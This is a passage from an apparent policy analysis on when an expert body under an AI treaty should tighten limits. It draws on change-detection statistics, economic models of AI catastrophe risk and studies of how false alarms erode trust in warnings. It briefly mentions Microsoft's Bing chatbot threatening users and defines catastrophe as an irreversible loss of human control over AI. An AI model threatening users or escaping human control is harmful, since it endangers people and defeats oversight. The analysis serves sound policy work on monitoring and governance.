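So far the members have judged each review on its own, but in practice evidence builds up gradually and a danger can begin at any time. Statisticians study this problem as quickest-change detection. Observations follow one pattern until some unknown moment and another pattern afterwards, and the observer wants to notice the change soon without raising too many false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) lists applications from machine monitoring to spotting the start of an epidemic.

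The best-known procedure is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. For each new observation, the observer calculates how much better the "changed" pattern fits it than the "normal" pattern (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero. The total tends to stay near zero before the change, then climbs after it. The observer raises the alarm when the total reaches a set level.

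*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average of the observations rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th, too little to see by eye. With the alarm level at 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 observations later, or two months later at one observation a day. An alarm level of 1 would have detected the change much sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

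Gary Lorden gave this trade-off a precise form in 1971. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains, he measured false alarms by the average time until one occurs when nothing has changed, and delay by its worst case. He showed that CUSUM comes as close as any procedure can to the smallest worst-case delay as false alarms become very rare. The alarm level only has to be the logarithm of the required time between false alarms, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025). If that time is γ, the delay is roughly

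ln γ / D,

where D is the average amount of evidence each observation supplies after the change. Xie and colleagues also report a lower bound by the statistician Tze Leung Lai. No procedure with equally rare false alarms can do appreciably better, however skilled the people who run it.

Because of the logarithm, making false alarms much rarer adds relatively little delay. In simulations of a related procedure by Veeravalli and Banerjee, cutting the probability of a false alarm more than 20,000-fold, from 12% to 0.00056%, increased the average delay only from about 7 observations to about 28.

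Suppose that an expert body runs one set of tests a month, and that danger would raise the average score by one standard deviation. D is then 0.5. If the members accept a false alarm every 10 years on average, they will need about 9.6 months to detect the danger. Better tests shorten this delay more than accepting more frequent false alarms does. If better tests doubled the rise in score to two standard deviations, D would be 2 and the delay would fall to 2.4 months. With the original tests, members would have to accept a false alarm every year to cut the delay to five months.

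Many expert bodies would judge each year's results afresh, without a running total. The Shewhart chart, an older tool from factory quality control, similarly compares only the latest observation with a limit. Xie and colleagues note that it ignores past evidence, which matters most when the change is small. But for a given rate of false alarms, it has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens. Members could therefore use both methods, judging each year alone to catch sudden capability jumps and keeping a running total to catch slow drift.

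The theory assumes more than an expert body would know. In its classic form, the change is abrupt and the observer knows what the observations look like before and after it. But nobody knows what test scores a dangerous AI system would produce, and AI capabilities rise continuously. The delays above are therefore probably underestimates.

### A yearly review and a four-month doubling

A delay of a few months matters more when the technology moves fast. The table combines the monthly tests from the last example with the faster end of the UN panel's estimate, in which AI agents' task length doubles every four months.

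| Average time between false alarms | Delay in detecting danger | Growth in task length during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.0 months | 2.4-fold |
| 10 years | 9.6 months | 5.3-fold |
| 100 years | 14.2 months | 12-fold |

Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about 4.6 months to the delay, during which systems become 2.2 times as capable by this measure. As false alarms fall, the capability developers can reach during the delay therefore grows faster than the delay itself.

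The gap between annual reviews adds to the problem. Suppose AI agents become dangerous once they can complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and this year's review finds them at 4 hours. If that task length doubles every four months, they reach 16 hours after eight months, four months before the next review. By the time of that review, they are at 32 hours.

With yearly reviews and a four-month doubling, members would have to tighten the rules once agents reached 2 hours, an eighth of the dangerous level, to be safe. If the doubling took seven months, they could wait until nearly 5 hours. With reviews every three months and the four-month doubling, they could wait until about 9.5 hours, which would give developers and users nine more months under the old limit at no extra risk. More frequent reviews are one of the few changes that reduce the harm from both mistakes.

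These calculations depend on a rate that may not last, since a compute cap would slow it and AI itself could speed it up. Gan's scenario relies on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and begins when AI fully automates software engineering. In it, available compute doubles every six months. By the end, when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, research is ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute. Without regulation the period lasts 18 months, so a yearly review would happen once or twice in that time.

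### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible choices. Suppose someone wants to build on wilderness, and people will later know better what it is worth. Preserving it now leaves open the choice to build later, but building is permanent. Preserving it therefore has an extra value, which economists call option value, beyond the expected benefits of the wilderness itself.

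The provisional tightening was an example. If p is 1%, tightening for the whole year loses 0.5 on average, so doing nothing looks better. Tightening for a month and then deciding gains 0.39 on average. The difference between that and doing nothing is the value of being able to decide later, with better information.

Some costs of tightening are irreversible too, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a delayed treatment, so this argument doesn't always favor caution. In the same example, the provisional tightening at 1% is no longer worth it if more than about half of the year's cost is incurred in the first month and can't be recovered. In that case, the option value lies in waiting for evidence before tightening.

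Charles Kolstad studied this conflict in climate policy in the 1990s. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere, which favours cutting emissions early, but money spent on cleaner power plants can't be recovered, which favours waiting. Either effect can be stronger. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in 2000 that the prospect of better science does not always justify more caution today, because the answer also depends on people's attitudes to risk. The fact that some losses are irreversible therefore doesn't settle whether an expert body should tighten. Its members have to ask which losses they could undo and how soon they will know more.

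Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI. In their model, industries can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may prove disastrous. If the disaster comes, some industries that switched can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people grow more confident that none will come. The best policy is to start with few industries and, under reasonable conditions, to speed up adoption only when people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

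Confidence of this kind grows slowly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the technology is disastrous, and that a disastrous technology would reveal itself at a rate of 10% a year. If ten years pass without this happening, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula still gives a 3.9% chance that the technology is disastrous.

They also find that a technology that grows faster should be adopted more slowly, at least after some point. Faster growth makes a disaster worse, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large future benefits. This result assumes that damage rises in proportion to the technology's power and exceeds its benefits. Without that assumption, faster growth can justify faster adoption.

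In their model, people learn at the same speed however widely the technology is used. If people instead learn mainly by using it, restrictions also slow learning, and there is a case for adopting it faster, especially where use is easy to reverse. This affects which kind of limit an expert body should choose. A cap that stops all large training runs leaves researchers with no new systems to study. A limit on release that allows testing in secure facilities could restrict the danger while still letting researchers gather evidence.

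### Pricing delay against catastrophe

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should use an AI that raises their consumption by 10% a year but has some chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile if six times that year's chance of extinction is less than 10%, so the action threshold at today's living standards is about 1.7% a year.

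In Jones's simplest case, people value each proportional rise in consumption equally. If the AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, they should use it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if they survive. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should stop at once. Jones admits he made up both risks. An expert body that couldn't tell 1% from 2% wouldn't know which policy to choose.

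The result also changes if extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a common choice in economics, and a yearly risk of 1%, people should stop after 4.5 years, when they would be 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. With a coefficient of 3, they should stop after 2.4 years. Even infinite wealth would then add only a limited amount to their well-being, so they have little reason to gamble for it.

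Jones makes one large exception, for AI that also helps people live longer. Its benefits and risks can then both be measured in years of life, and people may reasonably accept much greater danger. Bostrom (2026) starts from this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep their risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as its chance of killing everyone is below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

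Few people choose between launching now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. On his assumptions, about 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by roughly 2.5 percentage points, or somewhat less if that chance is already high. In most cases, the best delay is a few years or less. It is shorter when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

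In a later version of the model, developers can run safety tests, and the best policy is to launch early if the systems keep passing and wait if they keep failing. This is close to what a trigger does. Bostrom's simulated tests can usually identify a terrible system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. He generally favors a brief pause after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, when they can study the system itself. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

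His conclusions depend heavily on his choice to count only people already alive and leave future generations for later work. Anyone who includes the billions who might never be born would put L far higher and accept much longer delays. The 1,400 years are speculative too. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent.

Gan's model is closer to the problem of a treaty because it limits both danger and delay. In the model, a regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, will never exceed about 1%. The regulator also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival doesn't take the lead.

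It may be impossible to keep both promises, to stay under the danger ceiling and to finish development within 30 months. In the scenario, the final system without safety research would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even with all the company's compute, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the work would take at least 17.2 months in total. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take more than 30 months and no policy could meet both limits. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

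When both promises are feasible, one policy is to work on safety first and then develop AI at the original pace with the larger stock of chips available by then. At the lowest productivity for which this works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

Gan reports the risk and the cost separately, but the rule p × e × L > C can combine them. The policy removes 67 percentage points of risk for 13% of five years' services. It is worth the cost if losing control of AI would be worse than losing about a fifth of those services, and nearly everyone would accept that it would be. If the risk at full speed were 0.75% and the policy reduced it in the same proportion, the loss would have to exceed 19 times the value of all the services. That is still a modest figure for a global catastrophe, but not everybody would accept it without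 argument. The 75% risk at full speed is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and few opponents of tightening would agree with it.

### The evidence dilemma

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, describes the risk of making either mistake as an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures they adopt early on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a danger may arrive before they are ready, particularly if capabilities improve suddenly.

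Some researchers and politicians would resolve the dilemma by requiring strong evidence before governments act. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote several of them, including 17 academics who want a high evidentiary standard for major policy commitments. Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard favours inaction because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 academics did not list their industry affiliations.

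A useful example for an expert body is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. Nine successes were weak evidence of safety, because even with a 28% chance of disaster on every flight, a shuttle would complete nine in a row about one time in twenty. If an AI treaty went through nine yearly reviews without a disaster, that would be equally weak evidence that the yearly risk was below 2%.

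A standard of proof sets an action threshold, and so implies a view of how large the averted loss is relative to the cost of tightening. If a treaty lets members tighten only when danger is more likely than not, the threshold is 50%, which makes sense only if the loss averted is at most twice the cost. Few people who have thought about uncontrollable AI believe the loss would be that small. A negotiator who wants "conclusive" evidence therefore implies, perhaps unintentionally, that the worst missed trigger is hardly worse than a false alarm.

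Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, which limit what developers may do. But they argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules, such as registering models, reporting incidents and letting outsiders assess risks. These cost little and produce the missing evidence. In the invented case, a reporting rule that cost 0.02 and averted 5% of the loss would have a threshold of 0.4%, against 2% for the stricter cap. An expert body could therefore have two triggers, a low one for more reporting and a high one for a lower cap.

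Members don't need an exact figure for p. They need to judge whether it is above or below the threshold, which is easier when p is very high or very low. Critics object that nobody knows p, and Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider estimates of the probability of such risks meaningless without past data to calibrate them. The lack of data is a good reason to distrust a figure such as 3.7%. But members who refuse to estimate p still have to change the limit or leave it alone, and if they leave it alone they are acting as though p were below the threshold. When p could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the calculation doesn't settle the choice, and paying for better tests is probably worth more than either option.

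The two camps may disagree less than their slogans suggest. In September 2024, the month he vetoed the state's AI safety bill, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked three academics to prepare advice on regulating advanced AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harms that have already happened. It acknowledges that experts disagree on the probabilities. It also recommends that lawmakers provide ways to update thresholds, and to replace compute as the measure if it stops being a good one. Bommasani and one of the three academics, Fei-Fei Li, had also been among the 17.

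### Disagreement about the loss

States may never agree on L. MIRI's staff fear human extinction, while the Chinese experts at the Hong Kong forum worried more about a general slowdown. With C at 1 and e at 0.5, a government that puts L at 10 has an action threshold of 20%, and one that puts it at 10,000 has a threshold of 0.02%. If the probability falls between those thresholds, the two governments will disagree about whether to act even if they agree on every fact.

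Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because governments represent people in different situations. Jones points out that people with low incomes have more to gain from growth and should accept greater risks for it. In his model with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the threshold is 1.7% a year for someone with average American consumption, 4% for someone who consumes half as much, and about 1% for someone who consumes 50% more. Poorer countries could therefore oppose a tightening that richer ones support without either being careless or dishonest. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have similar reasons to want AI sooner.

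Good tests make the disagreement matter less. In the earlier example, an alarm meant a 32% chance of danger, which is above both governments' thresholds, so both would tighten. After a review without an alarm, the chance was 0.6%, and only the more worried government would still want to tighten. A lower C also makes the disagreement matter less. If C were a tenth as large for a provisional measure, both thresholds would fall tenfold, and both governments would tighten at any probability above 2%.

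Negotiators can also agree on an action threshold without agreeing on L. They could bargain over the probability directly, as they would over the compute cap, and each government could have its own reasons for accepting 3%. The number would be a political compromise, but the expert body would then only have to estimate p, which is a technical task, and not decide how bad a catastrophe would be.

Governments could strike the bargain most easily before anyone knows whose training run the first alarm will stop. After an alarm, the government whose companies stand to lose most has a motive to play down the danger, and its rivals have a motive to exaggerate it. A fixed threshold would not remove those motives. The governments would then argue about p through the experts they had nominated, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell a scientific disagreement from a commercial one.

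## Laboratory experiments on repeated false alarms

The calculations in the theory section used an invented figure for how much trust a false alarm destroys. Psychologists have studied this loss in the laboratory since the 1970s. They give volunteers warnings that are wrong a known share of the time and record how the volunteers respond. They assign the warnings at random, so the warnings probably cause any large difference between groups. But most of the volunteers are students at a screen with a few dollars at stake, and their situation is very different from that of a government deciding whether to follow an expert body.

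The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did the founding work. His book *Cry Wolf* (1984) describes experiments in which he threatened people with a painful electric shock and then called it off. Each cancelled threat made people trust the warning system less, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. Researchers in this tradition often used heart rate to measure fear, but heart rate depends on more than whether someone believes a threat. In 1971, Hess and Breznitz had 96 people wait six minutes for a shock they could not avoid. Half of them did a stressful task during the wait, finishing 30 seconds before the shock was due, and their heart rates then suggested less fear than those of people who had only waited. Fear is also a poor measure of compliance, since people can be frightened and do nothing, or take precautions calmly.

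### Matching the alarm's reliability

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered all of them or none.

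Matching is a bad strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them is right 75% of the time, but one who answers a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time. The loss is greater when ignoring a real danger does much more harm than answering a false alarm. In the earlier invented example, an expert body's tests raised 140 alarms in 1,000 reviews, and 45 of them were real. Governments that matched would act on about 45 of the 140 alarms but only about 14 of the 45 real ones, so they would lose about two-thirds of the benefit of the tests.

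In practice a government wouldn't choose at random, because it would look at the evidence behind each alarm. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how much that helps. In four experiments, 256 participants did a quality-control job with the help of an alarm system while working on one or two other tasks. The share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. The experimenters varied this share by changing how common faults were, without changing the detector. An expert body would be in the same position if it kept the same tests while danger became rarer.

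Most participants left many alarms unanswered when at most half of the alarms were true and they had no way to check them. This cry-wolf effect was much smaller when participants could check an alarm against the raw data, even if checking took more effort, although the result depended on how much other work they had.

MIRI's treaty drafts don't require the Director-General to publish evidence, so governments that can't repeat the tests would be in the same position as the participants who couldn't check. Those governments would be the most likely to start ignoring alarms after a few false ones.

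Responses may also worsen quickly once reliability falls below a certain level. Manzey and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people mostly responded at once when at least 39% of alarms were true, but much more slowly when only 25% were. In the invented tests, 32% of alarms were true, which is between those two figures.

### Compliance and reliance

In research on warning systems, "compliance" means acting on an alarm, and "reliance" means relaxing when there is no alarm. Under an AI treaty, a government complies if it enforces a tighter limit that the expert body has called for. It relies on the body if it leaves the limit alone when the members see no danger, and does not add its own monitoring or restrictions.

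Joachim Meyer, who developed the distinction, argued that false alarms should reduce compliance and missed dangers should reduce reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a report they published as a journal article in 2007. They asked 32 students to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge for faults. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and half the trials contained a fault.

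The students worked in four groups of eight. One group had no help, and another had an aid that announced every fault and nothing else. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One of these aids caught all 40 faults but also gave 32 false alarms. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults. Students knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
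|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to report a fault | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Skill at telling faults from normal readings (higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Share of the aid's true alarms that students accepted | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Share of the aid's mistakes that students accepted | – | – | 35% | 5% |

The students whose aid gave false alarms did worse than students with no aid. They still accepted 93% of the true alarms, but they took more than four times as long to do so as students with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also steered worse before any alarm had sounded. They were watching the gauge when they could have ignored it, since this aid never missed a real problem. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses reduced only reliance.

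Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may damage people's general opinion of a system more than misses do, because people notice a false alarm immediately but may notice a miss late or not at all. This matters for a treaty because an expert body's false alarms would also be more visible than its misses.

These results come from small groups, and one student's data was excluded because of unusually poor steering. The difference in steering between the groups with flawed aids could be due to chance. In this task, the screen flashed red after either kind of mistake, and nobody got hurt. People may judge a miss more harshly when it kills someone. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) raises this doubt about the earlier research. A train that mistakes an object for a person and brakes will arrive late, but one that overlooks a real person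 may kill them.

People may also react to misses by becoming more careful in general. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, ran an online experiment with members of the British public. In each of ten rounds, participants had 500 points and saw the forecast chance of an extreme season, with a warning if it was 60% or higher. They stated how much they would pay for protection. In one group, about 57% of the warnings were false, compared with 28% in a group with accurate forecasts. In another group, about 57% of the forecasts without a warning were wrong.

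People who had seen many false alarms paid less for protection after a warning, which is the cry-wolf effect. They behaved normally after a forecast without a warning, so false alarms did not reduce their reliance on those forecasts. People who had seen many missed alarms paid more for protection whether or not there was a warning. If governments reacted the same way, a missed trigger would make them more willing to accept the next tightening, including an unnecessary one. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues stress that both effects were small compared with the effect of the forecast probability.

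### Fewer false alarms or a stated probability

An expert body that governments are starting to ignore can require stronger evidence before it warns, which reduces false alarms, or it can state how likely the danger is and let governments judge. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) compares these two remedies. The article is based on LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), which gives the fullest account.

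The experimenters recruited 388 students and analysed the results of 354. Each student played the manager of a road-maintenance company on 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of frost was 20% or more. A computer aid advised salting when the probability of frost was above 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half of the students with an aid also saw the probability of frost. A control group saw only the temperature forecast.

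| Aid advises salting at | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Frosts missed (of 18) | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability | Cost per night if always obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 | $963 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $1,050 | $991 | $920 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $1,033 | $994 | $963 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $1,042 | $997 | $1,138 |

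The costs are expected values based on the chance of frost each night. The control group's cost was also $1,084, so the aid with the most false alarms did not help students who saw only its advice. Those students would have paid $121 less per night if they had always followed it.

Stating the probability helped more than reducing false alarms. For students whose aid used the 20% threshold, seeing the probability saved about $59 a night. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% saved about $16, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing the probability improved decisions by about 0.9 standard deviations across students, and the higher threshold improved them by about 0.2. Students who saw the probability also followed the advice more closely.

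The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that surveys of trust show whether people will follow advice. Students rated their trust in the forecasts highest, on average, when the aid gave the fewest false alarms, but their decisions then matched its advice no more often than the control group's would have by chance. Once the threshold reached 40%, the aid missed 11 of the 18 frosts, and LeClerc suggests that these misses discouraged students from following it. An expert body that waited for near-certainty could likewise become more popular while governments paid less attention to it.

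The cry-wolf effect was moderate. Students' compliance was about 9% lower with the 10% threshold than with the 20% threshold. The earlier example about trust assumed a similar loss from a single false alarm, but here it took nine extra false alarms in 60 nights. The experiment also covered a narrow range of false-alarm rates, since more than half of the aid's warnings were false in every group. An expert body whose alarms were usually right might lose trust more slowly, or it might lose more with each mistake because people expected better.

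Giving people a probability can make them less cautious when a danger is unlikely but serious. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, students who saw a probability of frost between about 17% and 23% salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, even though salting was the better choice. The action threshold for an AI treaty could be as low as 2%, but a government told that there was a 5% chance of an uncontrollable system might take this as a 95% chance of safety and relax.

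One way around this is to compare the danger with its usual level, for example by saying that the odds of extreme cold are six times higher than on a typical night. LeClerc notes that such comparisons lead to more caution in medicine, sometimes too much. In his next experiment, with 286 students, those who saw probabilities made better decisions on ordinary nights than those who saw only comparisons of odds. An expert body could instead state the probability together with the action threshold the parties had agreed on, for example by reporting a 5% chance of danger and pointing out that the parties had promised to act above 3%. This resembles the combination of advice and probability that worked best for LeClerc's students, though he did not test it at such low probabilities.

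An expert body could also use stronger language in its alarms. Fallon (2004), in *Combating Cry Wolf*, found that people responded more appropriately to spoken alarms that sounded urgent, which offset some of the cry-wolf effect. The body would probably lose this advantage if it used urgent language for every alarm.

### A handful of alarms in a decade

The students in LeClerc's experiment each received between 15 and 56 warnings and found out after each night whether it had frozen. An expert body might raise only three alarms in ten years. People can't estimate an alarm's reliability from three cases, so each case could strongly influence what they think.

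An experiment with drivers gives some support for this. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, drivers received alerts that an emergency vehicle was approaching. Those who had received at least one false alert were slower to move over than those who had received only true ones, but drivers with two false alerts did no worse than drivers with one. If governments behaved this way, the first false alarm would do most of the damage, so an expert body would have the most to lose early in a treaty's life. The paper also cites a 2012 experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc, in which people who had experienced large forecast errors early on did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

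Other experiments with drivers found little or no cry-wolf effect. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were reliable. The same article cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally despite different rates of false alarms. The size of the cry-wolf effect depends on the task, and nobody has yet shown which task is most like enforcing a treaty.

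Because of the prevention paradox, governments would also often lack the feedback that students get, so the experiments apply best to alarms that later evidence shows to be false, such as one caused by leaked test answers. Governments would have to judge other alarms by argument, each with its own interests at stake. The volunteers in these experiments had no rivals who would gain from the roads being salted, and they didn't have to win a vote before acting.

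### People who oversee AI systems

The closest modern setting is people checking AI systems' work while receiving a stream of alerts. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) describes how tired operators may ignore a display that has given too many false alarms. If software handles more of the alerts for them, they may instead approve its decisions without looking. The paper proposes software that takes over more alerts when operators are overloaded, records every alert it handles, and regularly makes operators review some of them.

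The proposal depends on the untested hypothesis that data about operators' surroundings can predict when their judgement will get worse. But its record of handled alerts would also be useful to an expert body. If the members kept a record of every alarm they dismissed, and outsiders regularly examined a sample, the treaty's parties could estimate how often the body missed a trigger.

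## Field studies of public warnings

Unlike laboratory experimenters, field researchers study people who have lived with real warnings for years and could die if they ignored one. But field researchers can't choose who gets the false alarms. They have to compare places or dates that already differ in other ways, and those differences may explain what they find.

### Tornado warnings and deaths

The US National Weather Service (NWS) tells people to take shelter when radar or witnesses suggest a tornado is forming. About three in four of these warnings are false alarms, meaning nobody confirms a tornado in the stated area and period. The share of false alarms, called the false-alarm ratio, varies across the country, and researchers have used this variation to look for a cry-wolf effect.

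Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the local false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more. This held whichever areas and periods they used to calculate the ratio. They controlled for factors including the tornado's strength and the length of the advance warning, but they had no data on who took shelter. Regions with many false alarms might also have storms that are harder to forecast, in which case more people would die there even if everyone believed the warnings.

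Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and the length of advance warning affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the NWS could not save lives by accepting more of one mistake to avoid the other.

Forecasters have since accepted more missed tornadoes in exchange for fewer false alarms. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the NWS concluded that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Between 2011 and 2015, the false-alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70%, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters detected fell from 75% to 58%. If each detected tornado had one warning, these changes mean that false alarms fell from about 203 to about 135 per 100 tornadoes while misses rose from 25 to 42, or about four fewer false alarms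 for each additional miss. An emergency manager in Minnesota told the newspaper that not all the missed storms were a cause for concern, since some were in the weakest category.

False alarms also take up people's time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004. Warnings then covered whole counties. The National Weather Service now draws them around the path of the storm, which spares people outside it without leaving any more tornadoes undetected. An expert body could do something similar by tightening the rules for one training method or one type of model before it lowers the cap for everyone.

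### What people know about false alarms

Casualty figures don't show whether people stopped believing the warnings, so other researchers asked them. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people's impressions of past false alarms and missed tornadoes both lowered their trust in the NWS, and that people with less trust were less inclined to respond to the next warning. This evidence is limited because people may not do what they intended when a siren sounds.

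Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned households after 17 tornadoes or warnings between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks, and completed 804 interviews about what people had actually done. They compared the answers with each county's false-alarm ratio over about three years. Almost two-thirds of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, although more than half of the warnings were false in most of the areas. After allowing for trust and other factors, Trainor and colleagues found that the actual ratio did not predict people's perception of it, but that people in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have taken shelter.

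It is odd that false alarms would change people's behaviour but not their opinion of the warnings. People may get into the habit of not reacting, without keeping count of the false alarms. The ratio could also reflect some other difference between the counties.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, got a different result from four online surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States in the summer of 2016. On average, participants thought 39% of the tornado warnings in their area were false; the actual figure was 87–88%. Neither the actual percentage of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a warning. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, which Lim and colleagues call puzzling. One possible reason is that people who take shelter every time are more likely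 to notice when no tornado comes.

Participants also said they felt relieved and grateful after false alarms, and no angrier than after the warnings. About 58% expected to be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, though 44% expected to be more critical of it. Lim and colleagues advise undecided forecasters to issue the warning.

### Why the surveys disagree

We can compare the two surveys by using their published coefficients to calculate how the odds of taking action change when a county's false-alarm ratio is 10 percentage points higher.

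| Survey and response | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues: any protective action | −18% | −29% to −6% |
| Trainor and colleagues: taking shelter rather than doing nothing | −39% | −52% to −22% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2: any protective action | +6% | −3% to +15% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4: any protective action | +3% | −6% to +13% |

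Lim and colleagues' surveys were large enough to detect a drop of 18%, so too few participants can't be the explanation. The more likely weakness is in the earlier survey. Its 804 participants came from only 17 places, so they supply at most 17 different false-alarm ratios, but the calculation appears to treat them as 804 independent cases. A few unusual counties could have produced the result, and the true confidence intervals are probably wider than those in the table. Only 11% of sampled households gave an interview, and the respondents included too many women, white people and people over 65.

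About 30% of participants in Lim and colleagues' surveys lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false, and few lived where warnings were usually right. If people's response falls steeply at some lower false alarm ratio and then levels off, the surveys would have missed the fall. Participants also had to recall a tornado that may have happened years earlier, whereas Trainor and colleagues asked about one from the same month.

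The surveys and casualty data together suggest that a cry-wolf effect exists in some places but is not large. Other factors matter at least as much. In Trainor and colleagues' data, households without an emergency plan were less likely to act, and the difference was about the same as that associated with a 38-point rise in their county's false-alarm ratio. The plan may not be the cause, since careful people may be more likely both to make plans and to act on warnings. But the result still suggests that governments might respond better to an expert body's alarm if they had already decided how they would enforce a tighter limit.

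### Near misses

A near miss is a danger that was real but did no harm, such as a tornado that turned away before it reached a town. The National Weather Service can count a warning about a near miss as false, but the people who received it may not. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to describe a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about a storm that then weakened or changed course. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and some of these people thought forecasters had lied. About 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

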